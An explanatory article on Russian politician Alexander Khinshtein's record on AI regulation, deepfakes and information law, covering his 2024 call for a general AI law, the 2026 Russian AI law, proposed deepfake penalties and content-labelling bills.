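# Alexander Khinshtein on deepfakes, AI law and foreign platforms in Russia

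## Khinshtein's career and his role in the State Duma

Alexander Khinshtein is a Russian politician and former journalist who has run Kursk Oblast, a region on the border with Ukraine, since December 2024. For almost five years before that, he chaired the State Duma's Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications (the Information Policy Committee). The committee is responsible for internet and technology law in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. As chair, he promoted a law that obliges large foreign internet companies to open offices in Russia, backed a state register of popular bloggers, and called for a general law on artificial intelligence. He had studied journalism and law and came to technology late, after a career spent close to the police and the National Guard.

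### From crime reporting to Kursk

Khinshtein, born in Moscow in 1974, made his name in the 1990s at the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets. Much of the published material on those years comes from exiled Russian outlets that are openly critical of him. His investigations drew on leaks from law enforcement, according to IStories' *If You Can Handle It — You Can Handle It* (2025), and Meduza's *‘It’s half-reward, half-trial’* (2024) calls him notorious for working closely with the police. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the ascendant* (2024) adds that he published kompromat (compromising material) and readily went to court.

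Khinshtein entered the Duma in December 2003 and represented United Russia, the ruling party, there. In the term that ended in 2016, he was deputy chairman of the committee on security and corruption. He did not take part in the party's primaries that year, advised a senior party official for some months, and in October became an adviser to Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard. President Vladimir Putin had created this force in April 2016 from Interior Ministry troops, riot police and special units, and had put Zolotov, his former chief bodyguard, in charge. According to Meduza's *Former Duma member becomes Rosgvardiya’s ideology adviser* (2016), Khinshtein was to handle regulatory, ideological, propaganda and information work. IStories describes the task as building a "positive image" for the agency after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had exposed Zolotov's property,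 worth nearly 700 million rubles.

Khinshtein was out of the Duma for two years before returning in September 2018 as the deputy for a constituency in Samara, on the Volga, though short profiles sometimes describe his time in parliament as unbroken. On 22 January 2020 he took over the Information Policy Committee from Leonid Levin. He seems to have kept his ties to the National Guard throughout. Meduza's sources said in 2024 that he was still informally advising Zolotov on public relations.

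Putin appointed Khinshtein acting governor of Kursk Oblast on 5 December 2024, while he still headed the committee, according to Interfax's *Khinshtein appointed acting Kursk region governor due to need for crisis management*. Ukrainian troops had held part of the region since August, and displaced residents had protested in the regional capital against a governor who could not tell them what would happen next. Meduza reported that the Kremlin hoped Khinshtein would talk to residents and calm them down. A regional politician told IStories that the Kremlin had needed someone who could create "an information buzz". One of Meduza's sources thought he could return to the Duma at the 2026 elections if things went badly.

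He did not go back, and in September 2025 he won the governorship of Kursk Oblast with about 87% of the vote, on a turnout of 54%, against opponents who had lost badly to his predecessor a year earlier. On 5 December 2026, two years after his appointment, РИА Новости's *Хинштейн захотел написать книгу о работе в Курской области* (2026), a report by the state agency RIA Novosti, described him as still in the post and hoping to write a book about his work there.

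He publicized his government's work there but restricted some information about the war. He put cabinet meetings online, ordered officials to keep social media accounts, and published nearly 1,500 Telegram posts between late winter and early September 2025, by IStories' count. He cut short an official who was reporting how many drones the region had shot down that week, saying such figures should stay private. An acting minister who put the damage from the Ukrainian incursion at 750 billion rubles received a reprimand and left the job.

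### How a bill becomes law

According to The Moscow Times' *How Bill Becomes Law in Russia*, bills may be introduced by Duma deputies, the president, the government, members of the upper house and the regions, and by the highest courts within their own field. Khinshtein could therefore introduce bills like any of the Duma's 450 deputies, whether or not he chaired a committee. As governor he can't, because a region's right to introduce bills belongs to its legislature.

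The Duma's leadership sends each new bill to the committee that covers its subject. The committee studies the text, sometimes holds hearings, and recommends that the chamber pass or reject it. The chair has more influence at this stage than an ordinary deputy because he steers the agenda and presides over the discussion, so he can speed up or delay a bill. He can also speak for the committee when the bill reaches the floor.

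At the first reading, deputies vote on the bill's basic provisions. If they approve, the bill returns to the committee, which collects amendments and advises the chamber which ones to accept. A committee chair can do most to change a law at this stage, because amendments can alter its dates, duties and penalties. The chamber votes on the amendments at the second reading and on the finished text at the third. A bill needs a majority of all deputies, or 226 votes, to pass.

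The upper house, the Federation Council, then approves or rejects the law, and the president signs it or sends it back. Two-thirds majorities can override a refusal at either stage. A committee chair has no formal role in these stages and can only argue in public or lobby in private.

The Duma can pass a bill quickly. A law on online marketplaces and similar platforms, passed after Khinshtein had left, reached the Duma on 3 July 2025, passed its first reading on 9 July and its second and third on 22 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Duma passes law on platform economy* (2025). An amendment in those last two weeks brought the start date forward from March 2027 to October 2026.

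The 2023 law on electronic draft notices is an extreme case of fast lawmaking. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) counted 20 hours and 40 minutes from the law's first public mention to its third reading, and deputies saw the 59-page text only on the day they voted.

### Why his announcements counted

In a parliament that works at that speed, the people with influence over an important bill have usually settled it before the first reading. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, deputies have voted almost unanimously on the bills the government cares about. *Между контролем и дисциплиной* (Помигуев and Зарипов, 2024) attributes part of this discipline to amendments to the Duma's rules since 2016 that gave party groups and the chamber's leaders more control over individual deputies. Outsiders therefore need to know what the leadership intends, and a committee chair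 is one of the few people who both know this and talk to the press.

A chair also holds the post by the party's choice. РИА Новости's *ЕР предложила Боярского на пост главы комитета по информполитике* (2026) reported that the leader of United Russia nominated Sergei Boyarsky, Khinshtein's successor, for another term as committee chair when a new Duma was about to convene in September 2026. The chamber then elected all its committee chairs by a single resolution. In Khinshtein's last term, United Russia had won 324 of the 450 seats, enough to pass any ordinary law without other parties' votes, so companies had reason to prepare when the party's chosen chair said that a bill on internet law was coming.

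When Khinshtein left for Kursk, Mironenko judged in *PR man appointed Kursk governor* that Khinshtein had lately been almost more visible than the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin. He had been the main public voice for tougher rules on "foreign agents", the state's label for people and groups it considers under foreign influence, and had announced that YouTube would slow down in Russia.

Khinshtein's YouTube announcement is the best evidence that people were right to see him as a messenger. In July 2024, Novaya Gazeta Europe reports, he said that YouTube's download speed on desktop computers could fall by up to 70% if the company did not start obeying Russian law. The next day he blamed the slowdown on YouTube itself. Neither a deputy nor a committee controls the speed of a website, so other parts of the state evidently played the deciding role in the measures he described. It is harder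 to say how much he helped shape them.

Khinshtein's forecasts as a committee chair deserved attention, but they did not guarantee legislation. A chair may propose an idea too early, or only to see who objects, and the government, the president's staff or his own party can let it drop. No general law on AI passed while Khinshtein was chair, although he had asked for one.

Khinshtein's former committee now has a narrower remit. On 30 September 2026 the new Duma created a separate committee on digital development and artificial intelligence and chose Alexander Sidyakin, also of United Russia, to chair it, as Российская газета's *Госдума выбрала председателей комитетов девятого созыва* (2026) reported. It covers AI, digital platforms, marketplaces and unmanned vehicles, according to Кашеварова (2026), in *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию*.

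Boyarsky's information policy committee keeps communications, the media and personal data. He told Кондратьева (2026), in *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*, that he expects its work to overlap with the digital committee's because AI is involved in everything. Anton Gorelkin, another deputy who often speaks on technology, remains the information policy committee's first deputy chair, according to Ведомости's *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026). Both men have their own views on AI, and it is a mistake to attribute those views to Khinshtein because he sat on the same committee.

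### Roskomnadzor, deepfakes and labelling

Parliament writes the rules for the Russian internet, and Roskomnadzor, the Federal Service for Supervision of Communications, Information Technology and Mass Media, applies them. Russian news sites register with this government agency (RIA Novosti's did in April 2014), and it can restrict access to websites. Almost any duty that Khinshtein's committee placed on an online platform needed such an agency to detect breaches and act on them.

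A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. One example is an AI-generated video of a governor ordering an evacuation that the governor never ordered. AI-generated images that show no real person, such as a cartoon made from a written request, are not deepfakes.

Labelling means marking content as made or altered by AI. The mark may be a visible notice, such as a caption across the picture, a machine-readable tag inside the file, or both. A caption informs viewers directly, but a tag helps only if software, such as a platform's, detects it and acts on it. Neither does much to stop fraudsters, who have every reason to leave the mark off. A labelling rule therefore tends to reach people who publish openly, and authorities enforcing a law against harmful deepfakes need other ways to find the fraudsters.

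### His record on information control

Khinshtein's other laws show what he meant by regulating information. In March 2022 he defended the law that punishes "fake news" about the Russian army with up to 15 years in prison, and said that it applied to foreigners too. He later called for criminal charges against two Moscow councillors, Alexei Gorinov and Yelena Kotyonochkina, who had proposed cancelling children's events while children were dying in Ukraine. He also co-authored the ban on "LGBT propaganda", which he justified by calling LGBT "an element of hybrid warfare". The first case under the ban, against the publisher Popcorn Books in January 2023, followed his complaint. Under both laws, the state decides which statements are false or harmful and punishes whoever makes them. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have sanctioned him; the United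 Kingdom did so in 2022 in connection with the war.

### What the evidence can establish

Khinshtein said little about AI, and only in passing, so the source of each remark matters a lot. His own Telegram posts are the most direct source. A post gives his exact words, the date and the position he wanted the public to think he held, but it can't show that anyone else in the state agreed. Posts can also be deleted. Minutes after the Kremlin announced his appointment to Kursk, the local branch of the state broadcaster posted an obscene insult about him on its official channel and immediately deleted it, but IStories had recorded it.

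Other remarks are on record because he made them to reporters and news agencies published them, chiefly the state-owned TASS and RIA Novosti and the private Interfax. An agency report is good evidence that he took a position on a certain day, but weaker evidence of how firmly he held it, because such reports tend to quote a sentence or two, paraphrase the rest and leave out the question. Other outlets then rewrite the report, often changing "could" to "will", so the earliest version is worth finding. Sometimes an agency story only repeats a post, and the two then count as one piece of evidence. RIA Novosti's story about his book, for example, was largely copied from his post on Max, a Russian messaging platform.

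The text of a bill is the best evidence of what Khinshtein wanted the state to enforce, because it has to specify who must do what and what happens if they refuse. It reveals little about his private reasoning. Several deputies often sign the same bill, and the signatures don't show who drafted which clause or whether a ministry supplied the whole text. Amendments at the second reading may also make the law quite different from the bill he signed, so claims about what he proposed have to rest on the version he introduced.

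## His case for a general law on AI

Khinshtein made his fullest recorded statement on AI to reporters on 11 April 2024. According to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), he wanted a separate law on AI that would not hold the technology back. He expected the bill to come up during work on the Digital Code, a planned single code of Russian digital law.

Eight weeks before Khinshtein's call, Putin had amended Russia's national AI strategy, and the new version set the goal of a comprehensive system of legal regulation for AI. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, count 28 areas for regulation in the amended strategy, up from nine in the original. All three work at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. Khinshtein was therefore asking for something the president had already endorsed, and his reasons are more interesting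 than the call itself.

### The argument step by step

Khinshtein called the voluntary declarations on ethical AI that Russian businesses had accepted "very good" but said that AI still needed a law. He was probably referring to the National AI Code of Ethics, which is non-binding. Such a code does nothing about companies that don't join, but fraud is illegal with or without AI, and Russia's personal data law covers AI companies as it covers everyone else. Khinshtein needed an example of harm that existing law didn't cover to show that weak declarations justified a general AI law, but he didn't give one.

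Khinshtein told the reporters that AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and only "in the form of referencing norms", meaning provisions that mention a subject or refer to rules elsewhere but set none themselves. Interfax does not report which two laws he meant, and the count looks too low. Neznamov and colleagues describe an April 2020 law that set up an AI experiment in Moscow and gave its participants access to anonymized data. That law has AI in its title and does more than just refer to it. A second law, of July 2020, created regulatory sandboxes, in which the government exempts companies from certain rules while they test a technology. A third, in 2021, opened these sandboxes to driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones and telemedicine.

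Perhaps he left such laws out because they make exceptions for experiments and set no rules for everyone else. He miscounted, but his broader point holds, since Neznamov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Russia still had no general AI law.

Khinshtein then compared AI with the internet: "Today we regulate the internet, so why should we not regulate AI". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a new technology cannot be regulated, but it does not help decide what the rules should be. Russian internet law relies heavily on Roskomnadzor's ability to find and restrict websites and platforms, whereas anyone with a decent computer can download an AI model and run it at home, with no website to block.

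The comparison also gives little support for a *separate* law. In July 2023 Russia regulated recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a user sees next, by adding an article to its existing law on information. Parliament could have continued to regulate AI this way, one use at a time.

He also warned that lawmakers must be careful "not to harm and not to arrest technical progress". Hardly anyone in Russian politics would disagree, but it is difficult to know which rules do harm, and Khinshtein offered no test. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. That is mildly reassuring, but those developers were judging a light set of rules, so we can't infer from their answers how they would have fared under a general law.

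Finally, he argued that AI "cannot simply evolve by itself without human control" and that people must manage it. He pointed out that an ordinary PC carries out far more operations per second than a person can, and added, "Still, a PC depends on us, not we on it."

The comparison does show that a machine can far outdo people at some task and remain under their control, so AI's abilities alone don't prove that people will lose control of it. But a PC stays under control because it runs programs that people wrote, and nobody writes out the behaviour of a large AI model line by line. Developers train the model on data and then find out what it does. The comparison is reassuring only if AI is like a PC in this respect, and in that case human control would take little effort and would be a poor reason for a new law.

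PCs depend on people, but people arguably depend on PCs too, as a hospital or bank quickly learns when its computers fail. Khinshtein also didn't say which humans should be in charge. A user who can switch a program off, a developer who can retrain it and a state that can ban it all have some control over it, and each kind of control would need a different law.

### What he left out

Khinshtein did not specify penalties, duties for developers or users, or risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter duties on more dangerous uses. He said the matter was still under discussion and drafting had not begun. He mentioned both a separate law and the Digital Code as the place to discuss it, but did not say whether the AI rules would go inside the code or beside it. His request was so general that almost any later law on AI would partly match it.

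Two laws that affect AI passed while he chaired the committee, but there is little evidence that he contributed to them. His colleague Gorelkin introduced the bill on recommendation algorithms in spring 2023, according to the newsletter article *Алгоритмы на службе у государства и корпораций*. Gorelkin had first wanted to give users a button to turn the algorithms off, but gave up the idea after the internet companies Yandex and VK objected. Khinshtein's known connection with the subject is as a recipient of proposals from a commission of lawyers, which also wanted an off switch. ICT.Moscow reports that the commission sent them to three people, including Khinshtein, as head of the committee, and the digital development minister.

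The other law, from August 2024, lets the digital ministry require companies to anonymize personal data and upload it to a state system, where AI developers can work with it. Neznamov and colleagues link the law to instructions that Putin had been issuing since December 2020. No comparable evidence links it to Khinshtein.

Apart from his remarks on deepfakes, he has added little to this case since. In October 2026, as governor, he told officials to ask the education ministry about a pilot project to teach Kursk schoolchildren about AI and information security, according to RuNews24's *Курская область может стать площадкой для пилотного проекта* (2026). The project has no bearing on whether Russia needs a general AI law.

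### Postponement, then a government bill

In February 2025, two months after Khinshtein left for Kursk, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that this was not the time "to start with regulation" of AI's development and use. The technology news site www1.ru reported in *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* that Russia would introduce no such legislation for two years, because early restrictions could slow the technology and the government wanted to watch other countries first. Like Khinshtein, Grigorenko worried about progress, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Khinshtein gave reasons for having a law but none for having it soon, so his remarks contain no answer to Grigorenko.

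Others continued drafting AI legislation. One bill, under public discussion from the same month, would have banned AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm caused by neural networks (www1.ru, *Technology Development or Security?*, 2025). Khinshtein had proposed neither measure. By September, a Duma working group had defined AI so broadly that the term covered any software or hardware able to process data in a way "reminiscent of intelligent behavior" (www1.ru, 2025).

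The two-year pause ended after about a year. In February 2026 Grigorenko's office announced a bill that would define a "Russian" neural network, deal with copyright and set out the responsibilities of developers and users, as www1.ru's *Bill on the safe use of artificial intelligence is being prepared* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a draft on 18 March and closed it on 15 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*.

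The presidential council that reviews civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Large companies and business associations also objected, but the government accepted only some of their points, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*. The drafters dropped a ban on cross-border AI systems, the rules on liability, the rules on copyright in AI-made works, and a category of "trusted" models with even stricter requirements than the two categories that remained. By late June they had cut the text to 13 articles and changed its purpose from controlling the market to supporting large Russian models, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

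The bill reached the Duma on 25 June 2026, passed its first reading on 7 July and its second and third on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July. Российская газета's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reported Putin's signature on 26 July, and the main provisions took effect on 1 September.

### What the 2026 law regulates

The law defines AI in general, but its rules concern "large foundational models". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists the criteria, all of which a program must meet. It must have learned from datasets and perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a human's or better. It must find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict outcomes in line with goals that a person has set. It must also handle a wide range of tasks, serve as a base for building other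 software, and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

The parameter count is the only criterion that anyone can check with a number, and the threshold is low. Denuo observes that businesses now use models with 3 billion or more parameters. The other conditions exclude more systems. A shop's recommendation system stays outside the law whatever its size, because it does only one job. Until the government or a court decides, it is unclear whether a small general-purpose model performs at a level "comparable" to a human.

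Within this group the law creates two privileged categories. A "sovereign" model is entirely the work of a Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce its whole development, including training. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may include foreign components under an open licence, so a company could build one on the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. An industry source told the news outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national, Meduza reports.

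For both categories, the developer must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Models in both categories must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law leaves the procedure for this check to the government. According to Denuo, a developer counts as Russian if the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no second nationality, control more than half of its votes. A foreign partner could therefore hold a minority stake.

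In return, developers can receive state support, which may include money, property and guarantees. They may also train these models on copyrighted works without the owners' consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the works are publicly available without a paywall or other technical barrier. Denuo assumes that developers will pay nothing for this.

The law's most powerful clause lets the government name, from 1 March 2027, cases in which only sovereign or national models may be used. According to the bill's explanatory note, these cases would mainly involve state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer and force companies to abandon foreign models. Systems already running a large model on 1 March 2027 are exempt until 1 September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. The law does not otherwise prohibit foreign models. Grigorenko said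 the categories were meant to "mark" Russian AI so that the government could support it and encourage its use in critical areas, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

### How it compares with his request

On the available evidence, Khinshtein deserves no credit for this law. He had been governor for 15 months when the ministry published its draft, and the national strategy had called for AI legislation before he did. He says he worked with the same ministry on the Digital Code, but that doesn't connect him with any clause of the AI law.

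He got the separate law he had wanted, but it is much narrower than the one he described, which was to cover "the AI sphere in general". It excludes computer vision, as Denuo points out, and so would exclude facial recognition software that can pick a person out of a crowd.

The law goes further than Khinshtein did in supporting technical progress. He asked only that regulation not get in the way, while the law offers subsidies and free training data. It still may not speed up AI in Russia, because having to replace a better foreign model with a domestic one sets a company back. Much of the law deals with domestic models, data centres and traditional values, which Khinshtein did not mention in his April remarks.

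The law does least to meet his demand for human control. It lists "respect for human free will" among its principles, Meduza reports, and its definition of a large model refers to goals that people set, but neither creates a duty to keep a person in charge. Denuo lists three duties for developers of sovereign and national models: taking security measures, keeping technical documentation, and writing operating rules, including rules for taking a model out of service. The requirement for rules on taking a model out of service comes closest to what he asked for, but it does not establish who may stop a model that is malfunctioning.

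He had also wanted something firmer than voluntary declarations. But those developer duties apply only to companies that seek sovereign or national status for their models. Other providers have lighter obligations, such as telling users who owns the rights to a model's output and letting them label AI-made material. For now, a company can stay out of most of the law, much as it could stay out of the ethics code. That will change only if, from March 2027, the government uses its new power so widely that models without the status become hard to sell.

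## Deepfakes and the labelling of AI-made content

Khinshtein spoke about deepfakes two months before he called for a general law on AI. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had given the Ministry of Digital Development until 19 March 2024 to work out how to identify unreliable data, including material made by neural networks. In February, www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* reported that Khinshtein saw deepfakes as a big problem because cybercriminals had begun to use AI and were generating people's voices as well as their faces. But labelling AI-made content would mean adding many new terms to the law, including "deepfake" and "neural network", which he called a lot of work.

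No other statement by him on either subject is known. www1.ru credits the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta and paraphrases him throughout, so his exact words are uncertain. It is also unclear whether he wanted labels at all. When he, as committee chair, called the task a lot of work, he may have been asking for time to do it or explaining why he would rather not.

No known bill on deepfakes or labelling carries Khinshtein's name. But Anton Nemkin, a member of his committee, said that deputies were studying foreign labelling laws and consulting experts for a bill of their own, according to Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’*.

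Khinshtein's answer also addressed a slightly different problem from Mishustin's instruction. The ministry had to find ways of identifying AI-made content, which is useful mainly when the person who made it is hiding that fact. Labelling, which Khinshtein proposed, relies on someone who knows the content is AI-made and is willing or obliged to say so.

### One phone call and the law

Suppose a fraudster clones a company director's voice from recorded interviews and uses it to call the company's accountant. The caller tells her to send 20 million rubles to a new supplier by the end of the day, and she sends the money because she thinks she is talking to the director.

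Russian law already covers the theft. Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as taking property by deception or abuse of trust, and the method of deception doesn't matter. The caller would be just as guilty if he had imitated the voice himself, so a court can convict him without a legal definition of a neural network. For a sum this large, he faces up to ten years in prison.

The fraudster would probably have had less success with the bank itself. Senator Artem Sheikin said in June 2026 that modern banking systems do not approve a transaction on the basis of a voice alone (RT, *Сенатор Шейкин*, 2026). The accountant is an easier target because she has the authority to pay and no reason to doubt who is calling.

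The director is also a victim, since someone used his voice to rob his company, but the law gave him less help. Article 152.1 of the Civil Code requires a person's consent to publish or use their image, including photographs and video. In 2024, the article did not mention voices. If the fraudster had faked a video call, the director could have argued that the fraudster had misused his image, but after an ordinary phone call he would have had to rely on more general protections, such as those for honour and reputation.

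The rules on biometric data also fit the case badly. Russia's personal data law counts physical features as biometric data when they can identify a person and an organization uses them to do so. A bank that keeps voice samples to verify its customers is clearly covered and normally needs their written consent. But a fraudster who feeds an interview into a cloning program already knows who the director is, so he isn't using the voice to identify him.

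So the main gap in the law was that it didn't cover the copying itself. Somebody who cloned the director's voice and posted the result as a joke would have stolen nothing, and it would be hard to call the invented words defamation unless they were damaging to the director.

Khinshtein had a point that a law against the copying has to define what it forbids. If a deepfake means a faked video, the law doesn't cover the call to the accountant. If it means something made by a neural network, investigators must prove what kind of software produced a call that perhaps nobody recorded, and the law doesn't cover a fraudster who spliced together old recordings. If it means any sound that AI has altered, even the director's genuine calls count as deepfakes, because his phone uses AI to filter out noise.

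Lawyers still saw the lack of a common definition as a problem two years later. Vladimir Nikishin, who heads an institute for media security at a Moscow law university, argued that it made effective countermeasures much harder to develop. But his slides, *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (2026), suggest that Khinshtein's list of terms was too rigid. English-speaking countries commonly use the word "deepfake" in their laws, while others tend to describe the technique instead, as Russian drafters mostly did.

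### Longer sentences

In September 2024, while Khinshtein still chaired the committee, the deputy Yaroslav Nilov and Senator Alexei Pushkov proposed adding deepfakes to several articles of the Criminal Code. Their bill covered images and voices, whether genuine or artificially created, and the use of a victim's biometric data. Defamation by these means would carry a fine of up to 1.5 million rubles or up to two years in prison, according to TASS's *Russia may adopt bill on punishment for deepfakes use*. Fraud would carry a fine of up to 400,000 rubles or up to six years in prison.

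Six years is three times the maximum for the basic offence of fraud, so the bill would have mattered most for smaller frauds. It would have made no difference to the man who called the accountant, because he already faces ten years.

Pushkov called the bill unprecedented and hoped it would pass at least its first reading by the summer of 2025. But in July 2026, two senators and deputies from the nationalist party LDPR, led by Leonid Slutsky, were still trying to add deepfakes to the Criminal Code.

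Nilov and Pushkov wanted to create more serious versions of particular crimes, each with its own maximum sentence. The LDPR bill would instead add deepfakes to the general list of aggravating circumstances in Article 63, which judges consider when sentencing for any crime. An aggravating circumstance increases the sentence within the existing range but does not raise the maximum.

This bill's definition is fairly careful. It covers video, sound and images made with AI "or other technical means" of processing information (Бадич, 2026, *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством*). The material must imitate things a real person never said or did, or show an invented person whom criminals use in an offence. The definition would cover the accountant's caller even if he had spliced old recordings together, but not a human mimic who did the same harm.

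Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko replied that the government had already reviewed similar proposals in July 2024 and August 2025, and that its criticisms still applied. In the 2025 review, it had objected to treating the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance. An opposition party's criminal bill has little chance without the government's support in a chamber that United Russia controls.

The government was resisting such a change, but other parts of the state wanted it. Two weeks after the LDPR bill, the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that handles serious crimes, had its own draft, according to Life.ru's *СК предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с применением ИИ* (2026). The draft would make the use of information and communication technologies, as well as AI, an aggravating circumstance. Read literally, that could include a fraudster who only uses a phone, and if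 nearly every fraud is aggravated, the category no longer singles out the worst ones.

The television channel Zvezda's headline said that the Duma had backed the idea of making AI an aggravating circumstance for criminals, but the article, *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (Касаткина, 2026), cites the approval of one deputy rather than a vote. He is Anton Tkachev, a deputy chair of the information policy committee. Ведомости reported another bill on tougher penalties on 12 August, and Senator Kozhin also produced a draft in 2026. On 23 October the radio station Govorit Moskva was still reporting a proposal in the Duma to introduce criminal liability for deepfakes, which suggests that no earlier attempt had succeeded.

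There is a decent case for longer sentences, because a cloned voice lets one criminal impersonate hundreds of people he could never imitate himself, and it can fool victims who would have spotted an ordinary lie. But the accountant loses the same 20 million rubles however the caller deceives her, and a longer sentence deters only people who expect to be caught. Investigators would also have to prove that the voice was synthetic in a case where they can already prove fraud.

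### Who has to apply the label?

Deputies who wanted labels mostly had aims other than stopping criminals. In April 2025, Andrei Svintsov proposed that Russia begin regulating AI by making labelling mandatory. In July, Boyarsky, by then the committee's chair, argued that people have a right to know whether a human or an AI wrote what they are reading, according to www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025). He was thinking of media outlets that produce material automatically. That right would be a reason to require labels even if every fraudster ignored the rule.

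Two bills followed in November 2025. One would have required labels on "synthetic video material", and the other set the fines. The labelling bill covered video that AI had wholly or partly created, changed or processed so that it imitated real objects, people, events or actions. The law firm KKMP noted that this might include footage merely denoised or colour-corrected with an AI tool. The bill did not cover still images, text or sound on its own, although Khinshtein had singled out copied voices as a danger almost two years earlier.

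The labels had two parts. A notice such as "Generated by AI" had to stay visible throughout the video. A machine-readable tag in the file had to record that AI was used, when the tag was added and who owned the site. The tag had to survive copying and downloading and be impossible to remove without special technical tools.

The bill's worst feature is that it put the duty on the owners of websites and other online resources, not on the people who made the videos. A site owner often doesn't know how a video was made, and its maker has no obligation to tell them. KKMP concluded that owners would have to build systems to detect synthetic video and check everything they had already published. The fines ran from 10,000 to 50,000 rubles for individuals and from 200,000 to 500,000 for companies. A large platform could easily pay a single fine, but a small site could hardly afford either the fine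 or the detection system.

On 28 November the Duma returned the bill on fines to its sponsors because they had not obtained the government's opinion. The Duma later rejected the labelling bill, on 10 June 2026.

The government's draft AI law included mandatory labels for AI-made content on online platforms. Gorelkin told TASS in March 2026 that AI already produced more than half of the content on social platforms, and that its share could grow to 90%, at which point labelling every item would be meaningless. He suggested labelling human work instead, like farm produce in a shop, www1.ru (2026) reported.

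Azamat Sirazhdinov, an expert quoted in Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling*, also worried about needless noise. He expected AI to become as ordinary a tool as a pen, and people don't note which pen they used.

The 90% figure is a guess about the future, and it proves less than Gorelkin wanted. If labels were reliable, a missing label would become more informative as AI content spread, because it would indicate the small share made by humans. But labels wouldn't be reliable, because fraudsters would leave them off. Viewers who had learned to expect a label on everything artificial might then trust an unlabelled fake more than they do now.

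Gorelkin's alternative has the same weakness. A fraudster would readily put a "made by a human" mark on a deepfake, so somebody would have to check the claims. Somebody would also have to decide whether an article still qualifies if the journalist used AI to correct her spelling. Khinshtein's worry about definitions therefore applies to labels for human-made content too.

The government eventually backed down. The AI law that passed in July 2026 requires providers only to let users label AI-made material, and users can decline. This places little burden on honest people and spares site owners from guessing, but it gives viewers almost no new information, because a missing label may mean that the material is genuine or that its author forgot to add one or is lying.

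A month later, deputies Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev tried to make labels compulsory again, according to Парламентская газета's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026). Their bill, from the Communist group, would require anyone who provides access to large AI models to label what the models create or change. The government would decide on the format. РИА Новости reported that the bill aims to protect people from disinformation and reduce crimes that rely on AI-made material.

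This design is better than the one from November 2025 because the company running a model knows that its output is artificial and can tag it at once. It also isn't limited to video. The sponsors could use the recent AI law's definition of a large model, so some of the work Khinshtein had described was already done. But a criminal who runs a downloaded model has no provider to tag his output, and a tag inside a sound file doesn't help an accountant listening to a phone call.

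China went further than Russia in September 2025, when its first mandatory national standard for labelling AI-made content took effect. In Russia, the Duma's legislation committee approved an amendment that would ban AI-generated images of people in election campaign material, with an exception for candidates, according to the magazine Профиль (2026). Such a ban is easier to apply than a general labelling rule because campaigns normally have to identify who is behind their material.

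### How many deepfakes there are

The most recent published figure, from the facial recognition software company VisionLabs, is about 900 unique deepfakes identified in Russia by September 2026. Меркель (2026), in *Поймали в нейросети*, reported a tenfold increase in two and a half years. VisionLabs sells technology for spotting fakes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Dialog Regions, a non-profit that works with the Russian authorities against what it considers false information, counted 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, according to its slides, *Опыт противодействия АНО "Диалог Регионы" генеративному контенту* (2026). ДВ-РОСС's *Четыре дипфейка с участием губернатора зафиксировали в Амурской области* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Dialog Regions found 788 deepfakes that it rated as highly dangerous socially or politically, up from 162 in the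 same months of 2025.

Khinshtein called deepfakes a big problem just after a year in which this organization had found two dozen. He was either speaking before the problem had grown or thinking of crimes that the organization does not count.

Dialog Regions collects material by automatically monitoring 81,000 media outlets and 2.4 billion social media accounts, and the public can report suspicious items through chatbots. A system called Zefir then transcribes the audio, looks for duplicates and the original source, and identifies the people shown. It runs five models that detect deepfakes and one that detects generated voices, and a check should take less than five minutes.

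This method can detect fakes that circulate in public, but not those used in private phone calls. Only 2% of the deepfakes from 2025 consisted of generated sound laid over genuine video, while 81% used face-swapping, lip-syncing or both. Those shares describe what people post online, not how often criminals clone voices. According to *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal*, the Bank of Russia reported that fraud involving deepfakes grew 2.5-fold in a year. This figure is closer to Khinshtein's concern, but without a starting number, the increase could be a few cases or thousands.

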